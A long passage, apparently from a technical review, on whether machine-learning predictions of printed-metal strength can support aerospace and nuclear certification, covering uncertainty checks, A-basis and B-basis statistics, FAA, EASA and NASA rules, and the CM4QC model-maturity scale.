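How developers choose calibration data also matters. One of the datasets contained many readings from each of a set of simulated jet engines. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on random readings instead of whole engines, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 points in the worst group. The model had already trained on other readings from the calibration engines, so its errors on them understated its errors on new engines. Developers of models for printed metal can take the same precaution by calibrating on whole builds.

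### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A model could also decline to predict when its inputs are too unlike its training data. The simplest check measures the distance between the two. Lu, Riris and colleagues (2026) used a distance check in *Physics-based prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity*, which predicts the texture of printed Inconel 718. Texture is how strongly the crystals line up with the build direction, and it affects stiffness.

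Their model adds a machine-learned correction to a simple formula fitted to the data. It rescales the inputs and computes d, the average distance from a new setting to the five nearest training settings. It then multiplies the correction by

w = exp(−max(d/d_ref − 1, 0))

where d_ref is a distance that 95% of the training settings fall within. A setting twice as far away as d_ref gets only 37% of the correction, so the prediction moves back towards the formula.

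Lu and colleagues tested this by leaving out all 42 measurements made with the laser focused 80 mm away from the powder surface. A random forest without the formula had an R² of about zero. The model that combined the random forest with the formula reached 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the formula alone, and its 90% intervals contained all 42 measurements. But they had used this laser setting while developing the method, so the test was not fully independent.

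Lu and colleagues also limited laser power per unit area, because a setting can be close to the training data and still lie where the formula fails. With this limit, the model withheld all 54 predictions for a laser focused exactly on the surface. When they held out one experimental group at a time, the model issued 81% of its predictions, and the intervals contained 93% of the corresponding measurements. The intervals were reliable but not very precise, since their average width was about half the full range of the data. Any limit within a wide gap in the data would have given the same result, but the records do not show that they chose theirs before seeing the results for the withheld settings.

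A density model can catch unusual combinations of inputs that are each within range. It estimates how common each combination is in the training data. If the data roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a suitable distance is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose an operator usually raises laser power and speed together, so the two have a correlation of 0.9. A setting with both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance, D, of only 1.5. If power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and speed is 1.5 below, D is 6.7, and the model should flag the setting.

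Weighted conformal prediction uses the ratio of two densities to give more weight to calibration coupons that resemble the new parts. The effective number of coupons is (Σw)²/Σw². If one of 99 coupons has a weight of 10 and the rest have weights of 0.1, the effective number is only about four. When too few coupons resemble the new part, the method returns an infinite interval, which is equivalent to making no prediction.

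Lawal and colleagues found that the method gave no finite interval for 98% of test points in the five datasets where conditions went beyond the training range. This is sensible, but it leaves the engineer without a prediction. The few finite intervals it does give can still be wrong. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of specimens, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

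Disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65. Yet its 95% intervals covered only 60% of the measurements on average. Disagreement can therefore help an engineer decide which parts to test first, even when the stated interval is too narrow. This approach fails when all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong way.

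### Causes that the sensors do not record

All these checks are calculations on the model's inputs x. Two parts that differ in strength only because of their furnaces, as in Schur's study, can have exactly the same x. Any distance, density or disagreement computed from x is then the same for both, even with a larger network or a better density model. The nine unexpectedly weak specimens at Oak Ridge had sensor records that looked like those of sound steel, which shows that this problem can occur in practice.

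Sanpui and colleagues give the example of an unrecognised calibration error in a machine, which shifts all the parts it makes in the same direction. If the error began after training, nothing in the training data would reveal it.

Lawal and colleagues measured a similar effect in a roadside air-quality sensor. They trained models on readings from before December and tested them on the following winter. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the training range. But the season and the sensor's age had changed the relationship between its signals and the true level of carbon monoxide. The 95% intervals contained the true level only 71% to 92% of the time, depending on the method. This drop in coverage came in the first month of winter and had not shown up in tests on the earlier months.

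New strength tests can reveal whether a model's predictions are biased for parts from a new machine, and a few coupons can be enough if the bias is large. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 15 MPa and are independent apart from the shared bias, the average error of four coupons from the new machine has a standard error of 7.5 MPa. A bias of 30 MPa is four times that and would be hard to miss.

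Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking the share of recent measurements that fall inside their 90% intervals and investigating when it drops below 85%. They do not establish how often this rule would raise a false alarm. With 20 independent results, a perfectly calibrated model would trigger it about 13% of the time by chance, while a model whose coverage had fallen to 36% would trigger it almost every time. Such checks can detect only problems that affect the coupons as well as the part. They would not reveal a pore in the thin arm of a bracket if the coupons beside it were sound.

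## What proof of material strength do safety rules require?

Regulators had to deal with unseen causes of weak metal long before neural networks were used to predict strength. They mainly require manufacturers to break many specimens, design to a strength near the bottom of the results, and keep the production process unchanged afterwards. A model's prediction can replace some of this evidence only where the rules allow analysis in place of testing, and for basic strength they allow very little.

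### From coupon to complete structure

Engineers organise the tests for an aircraft as a pyramid. At the base, they test coupons, often thousands of them. For the titanium bracket, the next level might be a single lug with its bolt hole, or a thin arm on its own. Higher up, they test whole brackets, and then the bracket fixed to the structure it supports. At the top, the maker of a new airliner loads one complete airframe to show that it is strong enough, and puts another through many thousands of simulated flights.

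Coupons show how much the metal varies, because engineers can break many of them. Breaking one whole bracket reveals almost nothing about that variation, but it may show that the bracket fails at a corner nobody had thought to analyse. To connect the levels, engineers use the coupon strengths to calculate the load at which the lug should break, then break some lugs to check. Glaessgen and colleagues note that many practitioners treat the results of the pyramid as the truth, although they lack a physical explanation of how one level leads to the next.

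A process-property model would replace tests at the base of the test pyramid, so its errors would pass into every calculation above. In its *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that industry increasingly wants to replace testing with simulation at every level. It cautions that this could reduce safety margins for some printed materials, because their properties depend on direction and they can fail in several competing ways. EASA expects complex printed parts to need tests higher up the pyramid as well as coupon tests.

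### A-basis and B-basis

A designer needs a strength value that nearly all the metal will exceed. At least 99% of the material exceeds an A-basis value and at least 90% exceeds a B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The percentages allow for natural scatter in strength, and the confidence level allows for the limited number of tests. If many laboratories each tested a random sample and calculated an A-basis value, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 99% of the material exceeds.

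When strengths follow a normal distribution, both values have the form

basis value = x̄ − k × s

where x̄ is the mean of the test results, s is their standard deviation and k depends on the number of tests n. To find k, engineers take the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality z√n, and divide it by √n. Here z is 1.282 for B-basis and 2.326 for A-basis.

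Suppose 30 coupons have a mean strength of 600 MPa and a standard deviation of 16 MPa. Then k is 1.777 for B-basis and 3.064 for A-basis:

B-basis = 600 − 1.777 × 16 ≈ 572 MPa

A-basis = 600 − 3.064 × 16 ≈ 551 MPa

With the same mean and standard deviation, other numbers of tests would give these values:

| Tests | B-basis | A-basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 545 MPa | 508 MPa |
| 10 | 562 MPa | 536 MPa |
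| 30 | 572 MPa | 551 MPa |
| 100 | 576 MPa | 557 MPa |
| Unlimited | 579 MPa | 563 MPa |

The metal is the same in every row, but a manufacturer that tests only five coupons has to design as if the metal were 55 MPa weaker than it is, which usually means a heavier part.

A network trained to minimise squared error predicts an average, not an A-basis or B-basis value. If it predicts 600 MPa and is exactly right, about half the coupons will break below 600 MPa. Subtracting a multiple of the predicted scatter allows for natural variation, but it doesn't provide the required 95% confidence unless the developers also know how wrong the prediction may be.

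Handbooks set minimum sample sizes too. MMPDS, the main US handbook for aerospace metals, normally requires at least 100 results from ten production lots to calculate an A-basis value from a fitted distribution, or 299 results if no standard distribution fits. The chance that all 299 results lie above the true 1% point is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the lowest result can serve as the A-basis value. The equivalent number for B-basis is 29. CMH-17, the handbook for composites, has a standard plan of 30 results from five batches for B-basis and 75 from ten batches for A-basis, with smaller plans of 18 and 55 results respectively. The A-basis value of 551 MPa above is arithmetically correct, but 30 tests would not be enough for either handbook to publish it.

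The number of batches matters because coupons from one batch resemble each other. If half the variance in the example came from differences between builds, and all 30 coupons came from three builds, the standard error of the mean would be 6.9 MPa instead of 2.9 MPa, so the usual k would be too small.

Engineers could apply the same statistics to a model's errors. If a model overpredicted strength by at most 40 MPa in 299 independent checks, they could be 95% confident that it overpredicts by more than 40 MPa for no more than 1% of parts made in the same way. But those checks require breaking 299 coupons, as many as the A-basis value itself requires, so the test programme would be no shorter. If the model's errors were smaller than the natural scatter in strength, engineers could assign some parts a higher usable strength.

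An A-basis value usually describes machined coupons, so it may still be too high for a real part. AIA distinguishes between a "material allowable", which applies to the bulk metal, and a "design value", which also accounts for rough surfaces, thin walls and the operating environment. If tests showed that unmachined thin arms were 10% weaker, the bracket's designer would have to use about 496 MPa for the arms instead of 551 MPa.

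### Where the US aviation rules allow analysis

The US rules for airliners are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and those for engines are in Part 33. Five sections matter most for the strength of materials:

| Section | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25.603 | Suitability and durability of materials | Experience or tests |
| 25.605 | New fabrication methods | A test programme |
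| 25.613 | Strength values used in design | Enough tests to set them statistically |
| 25.571 | Fatigue and damage tolerance of the airframe | Analysis supported by tests |
| 33.70 | Engine parts with a limited life | Validated analysis, tests or service experience |

The first two sections, reproduced in the FAA's *Materials* (2014), also require control of production. Materials whose failure could affect safety must meet approved specifications that ensure the strength assumed in the design. A fabrication process that needs close control, such as heat treatment, must follow an approved process specification.

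Section 25.613 of the US federal regulations (eCFR), *Material strength properties and material design values*, sets the statistical standard for a material's strength according to what happens if a member breaks. If the load passes through a single member whose failure would destroy the component's integrity, the manufacturer must use a strength value with 99% probability and 95% confidence (A-basis). If other members could safely take over the load, 90% probability is enough (B-basis). Manufacturers must also allow for temperature and moisture where these matter.

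Two exceptions are especially relevant to models. Under the first, called "premium selection", a manufacturer may use a higher strength if it tests a specimen of each item before use and shows that the item is at least that strong. Developers of process-property models also want to rely on evidence about the particular item, but here that evidence has to be a test. The second lets the FAA approve other design values, so a manufacturer could in principle ask the agency to accept a value based partly on predictions.

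Glaessgen and colleagues summarise the airframe rules on materials and manufacturing as allowing only test data. The rules are slightly looser, because section 25.603 also accepts experience and section 25.613 has the second exception. Neither provision helps a new printed alloy much in practice, because the alloy has no service history and the manufacturer would have to persuade the FAA without an established method for doing so.

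Analysis has a larger role in fatigue. Under section 25.571, a manufacturer must show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. Because nobody can test every possible flaw at every location for decades, engineers measure crack growth in specimens, calculate how fast a crack would grow in the structure, and schedule inspections to find it in time. If this is impractical, as it often is for landing gear, they may instead set a safe life and replace the part before cracks are likely to appear. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.571-1D*, still calls for test evidence to support the analysis behind the replacement time.

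The FAA has also added tests where analysis seemed insufficient. In *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), it began to require full-scale fatigue tests to show that cracks would not develop at many sites at once within the aircraft's design life. Such cracks can link up, so a calculation that follows one crack at a time may greatly overestimate how long the structure will last.

Section 33.70 covers engine parts such as discs, hubs and shafts whose failure could be hazardous. According to the FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022), the manufacturer must show that loads, material properties and operating conditions are "sufficiently well known and predictable" to set a life limit. It must also assess the danger from flaws that arise in the material, in manufacturing or in service. This is hard when nobody knows that a kind of flaw exists, as happened with the contaminated Pratt & Whitney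 discs.

Part 33 has no explicit statistical rule like the one for airframes. In the presentation *Regulations for AM*, FAA specialist Ashforth (2024) argues that section 33.70 implies one, since material properties can't be well known without statistics. The FAA's guidance on printed engine parts also refers to statistical design values for all such parts.

The fatigue rules therefore offer the clearest opportunity to use a process-property model, whose prediction could form part of the analysis if tests support it. But the rules usually do not specify how much test evidence is enough, and Glaessgen and colleagues say that applicants must agree on this with the relevant FAA office. Separate standards for validating models are relevant to that question.

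The current system already relies on inference. Ashforth points out that specifications for printed alloys require direct measurement of only some properties, such as chemistry and tensile strength. Manufacturers infer many others, including fatigue crack growth and corrosion resistance, from the measured properties and the process having stayed the same. A neural network would make a more elaborate inference of this kind, but the current inference depends on a process that does not change.

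### A fixed process

Before production, a manufacturer qualifies a printer in three steps. Installation qualification shows that the machine is set up correctly. Operational qualification shows that it makes acceptable metal within its permitted settings. Performance qualification shows that it makes the required part repeatedly over several builds. AIA recommends that every individual machine pass all three, even if it is the same model as one already in use, and that the process then stay fixed.

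Replacing a component, moving the printer or updating its software can require requalification. Engineers must at least resolve whatever prompted the requalification, check the calibration and repeat some test builds. For a critical part, they should consider checking the whole process again. Glaessgen and colleagues say that requalification can take several months. An unplanned pause in printing counts as a departure from the process, so a review board has to decide whether the part is usable. The same researchers suggest that a validated model, combined with sensor records, could help engineers make such decisions faster.

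NASA locks the process in a similar way. *NASA's Approach to Additive Manufacturing Certification*, a course by Park and James on the agency's standard, describes each printer as a foundry because it makes the metal as well as the part. The record of a qualified process covers the powder, the machine's software version, the printing parameters and the heat treatment. A supplier may keep its parameters secret, but it must record the file's name and cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If five printers run an identical process, the later ones need fewer tests than the first.

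The wording of a specification can determine what counts as a design change. In Ashforth's example, if a printer's approved specification requires only that the machine be calibrated, the factory can choose the calibration method. But if the specification names a particular procedure, any change to that procedure is a design change that needs the FAA's approval. By the same logic, a manufacturer that named a particular prediction model in its specification would presumably need approval each time it retrained the model.

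A model's predictions are safer to rely on when the process is fixed, because new parts are more likely to resemble the training data. But if the laser settings never change, only sensor data can distinguish one build from the next. Models that adjust the laser during printing also fit poorly with a fixed process. Park and James describe a qualified process as having no dynamic feedback, and AIA warns that printers with such feedback are hard to validate, although NASA was studying how to qualify them.

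### NASA, EASA and industry guidance on printed parts

Three documents apply these ideas to 3D printing. NASA-STD-6030, published in 2021, sets requirements for spaceflight hardware. EASA's CM-S-008 Issue 04 dates from September 2025, and AIA published its revised recommendations a month later.

| | NASA-STD-6030 | CM-S-008 Issue 04 | AIA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Requirements that each NASA programme can tailor | Guidance that adds no new requirements | Industry advice, not FAA policy |
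| Parts covered | Spaceflight parts, including the most critical | Aviation parts of no or low criticality | Aviation parts of any criticality, mainly metal |
| Strength data for critical parts | Statistical values from a required range of powder lots | Statistical values, in draft tables only | Statistical values, adjusted for the part's features |
| Role of models | Neither required nor forbidden | Analysis supported by tests | Analysis supported by tests |

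NASA puts a part in Class A if its failure would be catastrophic. It then subdivides the class by how heavily the part is loaded and how hard it is to print and inspect. Data from too few powder lots can support only lower classes. Park and James give the example of a printed nickel-alloy pipe that carries liquid oxygen at −174 °C and about 11.6 MPa in a demonstration engine. A leak could destroy the vehicle. The plan for this pipe includes strength calculations, process controls, X-ray and ultrasonic inspection, and a pressure test at twice the maximum design pressure. The pressure test is valuable because it loads the actual part that will fly, but it shows little about fatigue.

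NASA's standard also has engineers compare witness coupons with the normal output of that printer, using limits on the average, the scatter and the lowest result. This is a stricter test than checking that the coupons exceed the design value. Suppose six witness coupons from the 600 MPa process average 565 MPa, and none falls below the A-basis value of 551 MPa. All six are strong enough for the design. But the standard error for an average of six should be about 6.5 MPa, so this average is more than five standard errors below 600 MPa. The process has probably changed, and the change may have affected fatigue life or toughness more than strength. A process-property model could provide an additional alarm here without its predictions being used to justify a design strength.

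EASA's document gives much less guidance on critical parts because it covers only those of low criticality. Its supplement includes draft tables for higher classes, but as background, not policy. Under these tables, parts whose failure would have a catastrophic, hazardous or major effect would need the full evidence on materials, strength and design values. EASA would be unlikely to accept S-basis values for these parts. S-basis values are minimums taken from a specification, and they lack the statistical assurance of A-basis or B-basis values.

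EASA also says that regulators are unlikely, as a first step, to accept a critical structure whose backup load paths are all printed, presumably because the same powder or machine fault could weaken all of them. Such a fault could undermine the case for using the lower B-basis standard for redundant structures, which makes sense only if the other members can still carry the load when one fails.

EASA and the FAA do not fully agree on how to classify printed parts. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to CM-S-008 Issue 4* (2025), the FAA objected to the term "no criticality" because every part on an aircraft needs an approved design definition. It was concerned that a manufacturer might use a low classification to avoid showing that it meets the rules. It also wanted manufacturers to treat printed metal as new technology and consult regulators before classifying its use as a minor change.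 EASA kept the term and defended a lighter process for trivial parts, such as a coat hanger.

AIA gives the most practical detail for critical aircraft parts. It recommends testing witness coupons from every build until the process has proved stable, and gaining service experience with less critical parts first. It advises against relying on an inspection method that misses flaws of the size present in the strength tests, since it might also miss larger ones. AIA says manufacturers currently use sensors during printing mainly to record problems and direct later inspections. They would have to validate and qualify a sensor system before using its data as a standalone inspection.

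### Nuclear components

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to follow much of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, an engineering standard. The code lists permitted materials and the maximum stress that designers may use for each. For the most important reactor components, this is generally no more than a third of the minimum tensile strength or two-thirds of the minimum yield strength, whichever is lower. For ordinary 316L plate at room temperature, the yield limit is lower, so the permitted stress is about 115 MPa.

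The code therefore relies more on large fixed margins than on a 99% statistical value. But a margin of this size would not protect against the worst printed steel, because the weakest specimen in the Oak Ridge data broke at 80 MPa. Adding a material to the code normally requires test data from at least three heats (separately melted batches). A plant can also ask the commission to approve an alternative that provides an acceptable level of quality and safety. Oak Ridge's idea of certifying a reactor component from that component's production data would probably need this approval.

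### Two failures of material evidence

Tests that break specimens give sound evidence only if people conduct and report them honestly. NASA lost two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when the nose cones of their Taurus XL rockets failed to separate. The extra weight kept both rockets from reaching orbit, and the losses came to more than $700 million. After the first failure, investigators listed several possible causes but could not tell which was responsible.

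NASA announced in 2019 that the cause was faulty aluminium in the frangible joints, which hold the nose cone together until an explosive charge splits them. The joints had not broken fully. According to the US Department of Justice, the supplier, Sapa Profiles, had falsified thousands of certificates over 19 years. Employees changed failing tensile results to passing ones, ran some tests too fast and cut some specimens incorrectly. The company agreed to pay $46 million.

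Falsifying test results in this way also inflates the A-basis value calculated from them, because replacing low results with passing ones raises the average and usually reduces the standard deviation. Neither joint involved machine learning, but a neural network trained on the false certificates would have learned to predict the false strengths. It would also have scored well on held-back data from the same laboratory, so only new tests by someone else would have revealed the error.

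The second case involved a much simpler part, a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine air intake of a home-built Cozy Mk IV light aircraft. In March 2025 the aircraft lost engine power on its approach to Gloucestershire Airport in England and landed short of the runway. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the elbow had softened and collapsed. The owner had bought it at an air show and understood that it was carbon-fibre-reinforced ABS, which has a glass transition temperature of 105 °C. Above that temperature a plastic loses much of its stiffness. Two samples from the failed elbow had glass transition temperatures of only about 53 and 54 °C.

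The original design used glass fibre and epoxy with a glass transition temperature of 84 °C, and an aluminium tube supported the inlet. The printed elbow had no tube. The airliner rules didn't apply to a home-built aircraft, but their requirements on approved specifications and operating temperature address these mistakes. A strength test at room temperature might not have revealed the problem. A process-property model would not have revealed it either if its user had entered the material as carbon-fibre ABS. Measuring the glass transition temperature of a small sample before the flight would have shown that the plastic was unsuitable.

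## How is a predictive model judged fit for certification?

Aviation rules that accept analysis supported by tests rarely specify how good the analysis must be. One exception, cited by Glaessgen and colleagues, is FAA guidance that lets manufacturers certify aircraft seats for crash loads partly by computer simulation, within set limits. No equivalent guidance exists for the strength of printed metal. The CM4QC strategy document of March 2026 tries to work out in detail what such guidance would require.

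### The CM4QC strategy

CM4QC began with a conversation in 2019 between Edward Glaessgen of NASA and Michael Gorelik of the FAA, who chair the group. A workshop in January 2020 brought together about 60 specialists from aerospace companies, government and universities. The steering group that followed has 31 listed members, including staff from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, GE Aerospace, NIST and the US armed services. Seven outside experts formally reviewed the draft.

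The document has NASA and FAA report numbers, but it isn't government policy. Its opening pages state that the group's purpose is "not to establish Federal policy" and that participants gave "non-consensus, non-voting advice". A manufacturer therefore cannot cite it as an accepted way to meet a rule.

The group studies "computational materials", meaning any simulation of how a material forms, what structure it has and how it performs. Manufacturers already use such models to design alloys and choose printer settings, but not for qualification, because regulators and their own chief engineers do not trust the results enough. Glaessgen and colleagues propose keeping physical tests but using validated models to choose the most informative ones, identify where a part is likely to be weak, and supply some of the evidence. They would start with familiar alloys, such as Ti-6Al-4V, and with parts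 whose failure would do little harm.

NIST's *Computational Materials For Qualification And Certification (CM4QC)* projects that the time to design and qualify a printed part could fall from 24 months to 6. Functional tests and qualification take up 12 of the current 24 months. The group has not yet done a demonstration on a realistic aircraft component, which is one of its next steps. Glaessgen and colleagues also expect that a significant share of future test data would be needed to build and check the models, which would reduce the savings.

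### Five levels and eight criteria

To judge whether a model is ready, the group developed a scale of Simulation Maturity Levels. NIST's *CM4QC Outputs* (2026) offers it as a spreadsheet. The levels are:

| Level | State of the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exploratory, with largely unproven predictions. Not suitable for qualification |
| 2 | Proven for ranking options or showing trends, but validation is incomplete |
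| 3 | Verified and validated for limited cases. Used mainly in research |
| 4 | Fully verified and validated for industrial uses. Mainly guides design and development |
| 5 | Widely adopted by industry. Predictions apply directly to qualification and certification |

Assessors grade the model separately on eight criteria, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level, so excellent data and software can't make up for a missing risk assessment. This rule is sensible for safety because a weakness in one criterion can undermine all the others. For example, a precise error estimate is of little use if it comes from the wrong kind of part.

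The level applies to a model in a particular application, so the same software can reach level 4 for one alloy and level 1 for another. Glaessgen and colleagues say that software companies cannot supply the evidence for every use, so the manufacturer has to help provide it.

The scale does not set a maximum error, so users must choose a measure of agreement between predictions and experiments and the threshold it must meet. For this reason, Glaessgen and colleagues call validation "always" subjective. One of their rules for choosing the measure is that a model should not score better simply because its developers widened its error bars. Coverage, the share of measurements that fall within the predicted intervals, breaks this rule when used alone, because an interval from 0 to 2,000 MPa would contain the strength of almost any steel.

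### Grading a network that predicts strength

Suppose a manufacturer adopts the Oak Ridge method on one printer and wants to predict the tensile strength of each new build. It has evidence like Oak Ridge's and has also done some of the paperwork that a research team would not need. Glaessgen and colleagues have not graded such a model, but a rough application of their criteria might look like this:

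| Criterion | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Application and model definition | Written description of the use, both networks and their limits | 3 |
| Range of applicability | Known range for each input, but level 2 also requires level 2 validation | 1 |
| Supporting data | Thousands of tests, but from only five builds | 2 |
| Model verification | Software tests and version control, as far as the criterion fits a neural network | 2 |
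| Uncertainty quantification | Study of which inputs matter, but no error bar on each prediction | 2 |
| Model validation | Tests on a random split of known builds, with no plan for testing on new ones | 1 |
| Performance risk assessment | Plans for assessing and reducing the risks | 2 |
| Documentation | Draft user guide | 2 |

The model's overall level is 1, limited by its validation. The 6,299 specimens don't raise that level because none of them tests the model on a build outside its training data. The same network could be given a higher level for estimating strength elsewhere in builds from which the manufacturer had already tested coupons to failure.

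This example also shows a weakness in the scale. The general description of level 2 calls for "proven capability" in ranking or trends, but for validation the level requires only a plan. The manufacturer could therefore reach level 2 by writing a plan and updating its range of inputs, without testing another coupon.

Level 3 is much harder to reach. The manufacturer would have to print more builds, keep some of them entirely out of training, and compare the predictions with measured strengths. It would also need a probability-based estimate of uncertainty, and software or procedures that warn users when an input is out of range. Level 4 requires validation for every relevant use, and level 5 also requires experience from service.

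Glaessgen and colleagues place most current computational materials tools at level 2, or at most level 3. They consider this too low for qualification and certification for now, though such tools can already help engineers plan tests.

### Why learned models need different checks

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the results match experiments. To verify a heat-flow simulation, an engineer can divide the part into smaller and smaller elements and check whether the answer converges at the expected rate. With a common type of method, halving the element size should cut the error to about a quarter.

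A neural network trained on test results doesn't solve a heat-flow equation, so this check doesn't apply to it. Glaessgen and colleagues suggest using the word "verification" only for physics-based models. For a learned model, they recommend setting formal requirements, such as a maximum error on data held back from training, and checking that the model meets them. Developers still need to test the code itself, since a bug in how it reads the laser power could make every prediction wrong.

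The word "validation" can be misleading. In many machine-learning papers, the "validation error" is measured on data that the developers used to choose between versions of the model. An engineer who reads that a network has been "validated" might assume that someone compared its predictions with independent experiments.

Glaessgen and colleagues warn that conventional machine learning can be "wildly inaccurate" outside the range of its training data, and they advise against using it there. The same applies to moving a model between printers, so developers should train it on data from both, covering the differences between the machines as well as the operating conditions. Glaessgen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of collecting data limits how much developers can cover. Even data from both printers cannot cover a difference that nobody recorded, such as a change of furnace.

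Glaessgen and colleagues designed the validation criterion around physics-based models and say it is not yet clear how to define suitable measures for data-driven ones. They add that nobody has thoroughly investigated whether the usual measures of error work well for physics-informed networks. The scale is therefore least developed for the kind of model that many process-property researchers now build.

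### Allowables that mix tests and predictions

The group's most direct proposal for reducing coupon tests is the "hybrid allowable", a design strength based on test data and supplemented by predictions. Glaessgen and colleagues list it as future work and don't give a formula. They also warn that a model may be too uncertain to produce a reasonable allowable.

A calculation based on the earlier example shows why the method matters. The coupons had a mean strength of 600 MPa and a standard deviation of 16 MPa, and their A-basis value was 551 MPa with 30 tests and 563 MPa with unlimited tests.

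Now suppose a manufacturer predicts the strength of 1,000 untested parts and treats the predictions as test results. Predictions vary less than real strengths, because they leave out the scatter that the model cannot predict. If the model is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 12 MPa, the standard deviation of its predictions is

√(16² − 12²) = 10.6 MPa

With 1,000 results, the multiplier k falls to about 2.43, so the calculated A-basis value is

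600 − 2.43 × 10.6 ≈ 574 MPa

About 5% of the parts would be weaker than this, instead of the permitted 1%. A worse model would give an even higher value. If its errors had a standard deviation of 15 MPa, its predictions would hardly vary, and the "A-basis" value would be 586 MPa. About 20% of the parts would be weaker than that.

A sound method would have to add the missing scatter back and allow for uncertainty about the model's errors, which can be measured only by breaking coupons. The predictions could then recover at most 12 MPa, the difference between 551 and 563 MPa that the manufacturer loses by testing only 30 coupons. The potential gain is larger with five coupons, where the A-basis value is 508 MPa, but five coupons provide very little information about how wrong the model might be.

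### Matching the evidence to the risk

The maturity scale grades the evidence for a model but does not specify which level a given decision needs. Glaessgen and colleagues want regulators and industry to develop guidelines that depend on how critical the part is and how heavily the case for the part relies on the model. The medical device industry already has such a method, V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018.

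Under V&V 40, a team first writes down the question it has to answer and the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer. It then assesses the model risk, which combines influence, the weight the model carries compared with other evidence, and consequence, the harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires more rigorous evidence. The standard gives no universal pass mark, so the team must set and justify its own goals.

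How much evidence a strength-prediction network for a flight-critical bracket needs depends on how engineers use it. If they use it only to choose which coupons to break first, its influence is low, because they still use the tests to judge whether the metal is strong enough. If it serves as an additional alarm beside the normal witness coupons, the existing protection remains in place when the network fails to warn. If it replaces the witness coupons, its influence is high and an error could kill people. The third use needs far more evidence than the others, even though the network and its average error are the same in all three.

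Behandish, Stinville and colleagues propose similar steps for AI models of metals in *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models*. The team defines what it wants to predict and the context of use, assesses the risk, and plans how to establish credibility. It then carries out the plan, records any departures, and decides whether the model is adequate. If the model is inadequate, the team repeats the process. Their case study concerns models that predict fatigue and creep from microscopic deformation early in a test. These predictions are attractive because they can take days, whereas direct measurement can take weeks or months, but the slow measurements also delay the evidence needed to check the predictions.

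Behandish and colleagues based their method partly on draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI in decisions about drugs. Glaessgen and colleagues also cite a medical precedent, the FDA's acceptance of simulation as a possible replacement for some animal tests. The comparison with medicine supports the general procedure, but the amount of evidence that suits a medical device may not suit an aircraft part.

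ASME also has subcommittees working on standards closer to this problem. In March 2026 Glaessgen and colleagues described one of them, VVUQ 70, as recently established to develop standards for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning. Another, VVUQ 90, is writing a standard on the credibility of simulations of airframe structures, and Glaessgen and colleagues expect much of it to apply to materials models too.

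### AI assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators are doing separate work on AI, mainly on systems that operate in service, such as software that helps a pilot recognise a runway. EASA set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper sorts applications by the role people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and level 3 systems act with more autonomy. The paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2.

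The central idea is "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate, and show that performance carries over to new cases. For a strength-prediction network, the conditions would include the printer, alloy, powder, range of shapes and heat treatment.

In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, and opened it to public comment until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. A notice of proposed amendment does not bind manufacturers, but it shows what the agency is likely to ask for.

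The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers the development of safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning, on board aircraft and in ground systems such as air traffic control. The first version, still a draft in late 2025, concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service.

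Neither effort provides a ready-made way to certify a process-property model. The joint standard concerns products that contain a learned model when they operate, and a printed bracket contains none, even if a network in the factory predicted its strength. EASA's concept paper extends further. Its examples from production and maintenance include finding damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images, which is similar to finding faults in photographs of a powder bed. But if a manufacturer used a network to set a design strength, the rules on materials would still require tests, even if good learning assurance supported the network's predictions.

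### Must a model be explainable?

People who want to use learned models for high-stakes decisions disagree about whether someone must be able to explain how a model reaches its answers or whether it is enough to show that the answers are accurate within stated bounds.

In the well-known paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models people can follow are often as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful variables. Rudin concludes that developers should use a simple model from the start instead of adding an explanation to a complex one afterwards. The results on small tables of printer settings fit this argument fairly well, since polynomials and decision trees often matched or beat neural networks.

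An understandable model also lets an engineer notice a false pattern. In Schur's study, strength appeared to rise with each build because of a difference in heat treatment. A metallurgist who saw a formula that added 5 MPa per build would ask why, and might find the answer in the furnace records. The same pattern inside a large network could pass unnoticed, and random test data from the same builds would appear to confirm it. Glaessgen and colleagues similarly criticise conventional testing because it often gives little insight into the physics and so offers no sound way to generalise to another material or process.

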